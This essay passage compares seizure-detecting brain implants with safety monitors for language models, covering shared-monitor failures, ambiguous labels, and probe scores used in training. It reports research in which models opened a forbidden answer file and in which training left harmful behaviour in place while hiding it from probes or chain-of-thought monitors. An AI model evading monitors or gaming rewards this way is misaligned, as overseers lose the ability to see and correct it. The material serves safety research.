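A physician who chooses a bad threshold harms one patient, but a company may apply the same faulty probe to every copy of a model. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this concern in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their work, institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes related research by Bommasani and colleagues, who measured how often systems built from shared components reject the same people. If one service wrongly blocks a security engineer, another may therefore do the same.

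Suppose each monitor has a 5% chance of being unable to detect a particular disguise. If 100 services build their monitors independently, about five will miss it. If they all share one monitor, the average is the same, but there is a 95% chance that none will miss it and a 5% chance that all 100 will.

An attacker who can choose between services needs only one blind monitor. The chance that at least one of the 100 independent monitors is blind is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, compared with 5% for the shared one. Using different monitors limits the damage from a single flaw, but makes it more likely that a determined attacker will find one that fails. If one successful attack could cause a catastrophe, a shared monitor could be safer.

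*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against settling this question with a quick analogy to agriculture, where planting a single crop raises the risk of total failure. It finds that variety has an informational advantage if the single algorithm is only as good as each of the alternatives. A company whose monitor is much better than its competitors' might reasonably share it.

Sharing also lets one repair reach every user. A bad update can reach them all too, so rechecking a detector after each change is even more important for AI monitors than for implants.

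### What counts as unsafe

A seizure has an electrical course that experts can examine. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) compared the two professions' readings of 1,528 brain recordings. The two groups agreed 97% of the time on seizures and status epilepticus, a dangerously prolonged seizure. This figure may make them look more reliable than they are, because two readers can agree very often by finding no seizures in recordings that contain none.

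The implant's short recordings seem harder to judge. For *Annotating neurophysiologic data at scale with optimized human input* (2025), Xu, Scheid and colleagues had nine epileptologists label the same 50 RNS recordings and found substantial agreement, but they describe expert labelling in general as often poorly reproducible. For *Evidence for long memory in focal seizure duration* (2021), a specialist checked long episodes from 45 RNS patients. More than 75% of the episodes were seizures in 25 of the patients, so counting long episodes would have been a less reliable way to count seizures in the other 20.

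When experts disagree about whether a recording shows a seizure, they are disagreeing about what happened in the brain. Whether a request to a model is unsafe also depends on who is asking and what the company permits. If a company starts to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic did to some extent with Fable 5.1, alarms that were correct under the old rules become false under the new ones. Rerunning stored prompts could produce the same number of alarms as before, so someone would have to relabel the prompts under the new rules to find the false ones.

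Labels can also be ambiguous without anyone noticing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. When a model is told to answer truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it was told to give, so a probe trained only on those examples could learn to detect either one. When the model was told to deceive, probes trained this way scored near zero at the last layer, ranking false answers above true ones. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive examples scored a perfect 1. The activations still contained the information about truth, but the first probes had learned to detect the answer the model was told to give.

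These problems are another reason to define the event being detected, since a false-positive rate means little without that definition. For an AI monitor, the definition also needs a date and the policy version.

### What happens when monitor scores enter training

Repeated stimulation may gradually change the brain. *Epilepsy Networks and Their Surgical Relevance*, a 2023 review, describes a study in which connections between parts of the seizure network began to change after about 270 days in patients who responded to RNS. *Interictal short-term high-frequency cortical stimulation modulates epileptogenic zone and distributed network* also cites evidence of reorganised networks in patients whose seizures fell by more than 90%. The two accounts differ on the direction of the change in the beta frequency band. Even a consistent change wouldn't show that stimulation caused the improvement,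 and it is still unclear how the treatment works.

One of the best arguments for tolerating the implant's many false detections is that the extra bursts may be part of the treatment. That argument doesn't apply to a language model, because refusals and steered answers don't change its weights, so a needless refusal gives it no delayed benefit. Steering can still affect the rest of a conversation, and an agent that saves notes can carry the effects into its next task.

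That changes if the developer uses the monitor's scores to train the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares two ways of doing this. Direct training changes the model's activations to lower the probe's score. Reward-only training uses the score to reward or penalise what the model writes, without directly training the activations that the probe reads.

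In one experiment, a model solved number puzzles while a forbidden file contained the answers. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Both ways of using the probe nearly eliminated this behaviour, but they had very different effects on the probe:

| What the probe detects | Original probe before training | Original probe after direct training | Original probe after reward-only training | New probe after direct training |
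|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Opening the forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Direct training improved the model's behavior but made the original probe almost useless. After a longer run on one model, the original probe's AUROC for harmful answers fell to 0.30, so it typically ranked them below safe ones. New probes could still detect the information. The main limitation is scale. The largest model trained in these two experiments had about 9 billion parameters, and the harmfulness results come from one run per setting.

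Libon and colleagues also used direct training. With a fixed probe, the training penalty fell to zero while the model continued to give harmful answers. Updating the probe throughout training reduced harmful answers, and new probes trained afterwards worked about as well as before. Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes does not necessarily make a model impossible to monitor. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe fails under direct training whether or not the developer updates the training probe. This is compatible with Libon and colleagues' result, which concerns new probes.

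The operators of a service that kept its old probe could therefore see fewer alarms and mistake the drop for better behaviour. Physicians face a similar problem if stimulation weakens the rhythm used to detect a patient's seizures. A low score also does not guarantee a useful answer. When asked how to make a bomb, one of the retrained models in Libon's study called chicken fajitas a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for them.

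Keeping the probe out of training doesn't fully protect it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average probe AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar material, even though training never used the probe.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have the same weakness. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites research by Baker and colleagues showing that training against such a monitor can leave the unwanted behaviour in place while making it harder to see in the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that training can avoid this problem. Its researchers rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their final output, and monitors generally became more accurate as the reasoning became more informative.

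### The best case for and against the comparison

Mineault and colleagues make the strongest published case for bringing neuroscience into AI safety. Both fields study systems with huge numbers of parts that nobody designed to be easy to understand, and neuroscientists have been doing so for decades longer. In their roadmap, they recommend borrowing selected properties of the brain and warn against copying it wholesale, since people are also biased and wage war. The neurofeedback experiment is a good example of selective borrowing, because it turned a method for studying people into a safety test for models.

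The main reason to use the implant in particular as the comparison is its long record, which includes its failures. Another reason is that many of its problems come from using a threshold to detect rare events and have little to do with biology.

That last point also supports the best objection, which is that if the useful lessons are statistical, they don't need a brain implant to support them. Spam filters and card-fraud detectors also look for rare events, and they face people trying to evade them. The implant does offer something different in the effects of stimulation, but Bartha's first condition is hard to meet there because researchers don't know why the treatment works.

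Neuroscience may not be the more mature field either. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that there is little empirical evidence that the field's common analysis tools help researchers quickly find what they are looking for, and proposes testing the tools on artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues' case also concerns brains and the methods for studying them, so it only indirectly supports a comparison with a medical device.

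The objection is mostly right about monitors that refuse requests. Fraud detection is probably a closer match for those, because a blocked customer or criminal can try again. The objection is weaker for steering because steering, like the implant, changes the activity that the detector reads, whereas declining a payment doesn't directly alter the customer's thinking.
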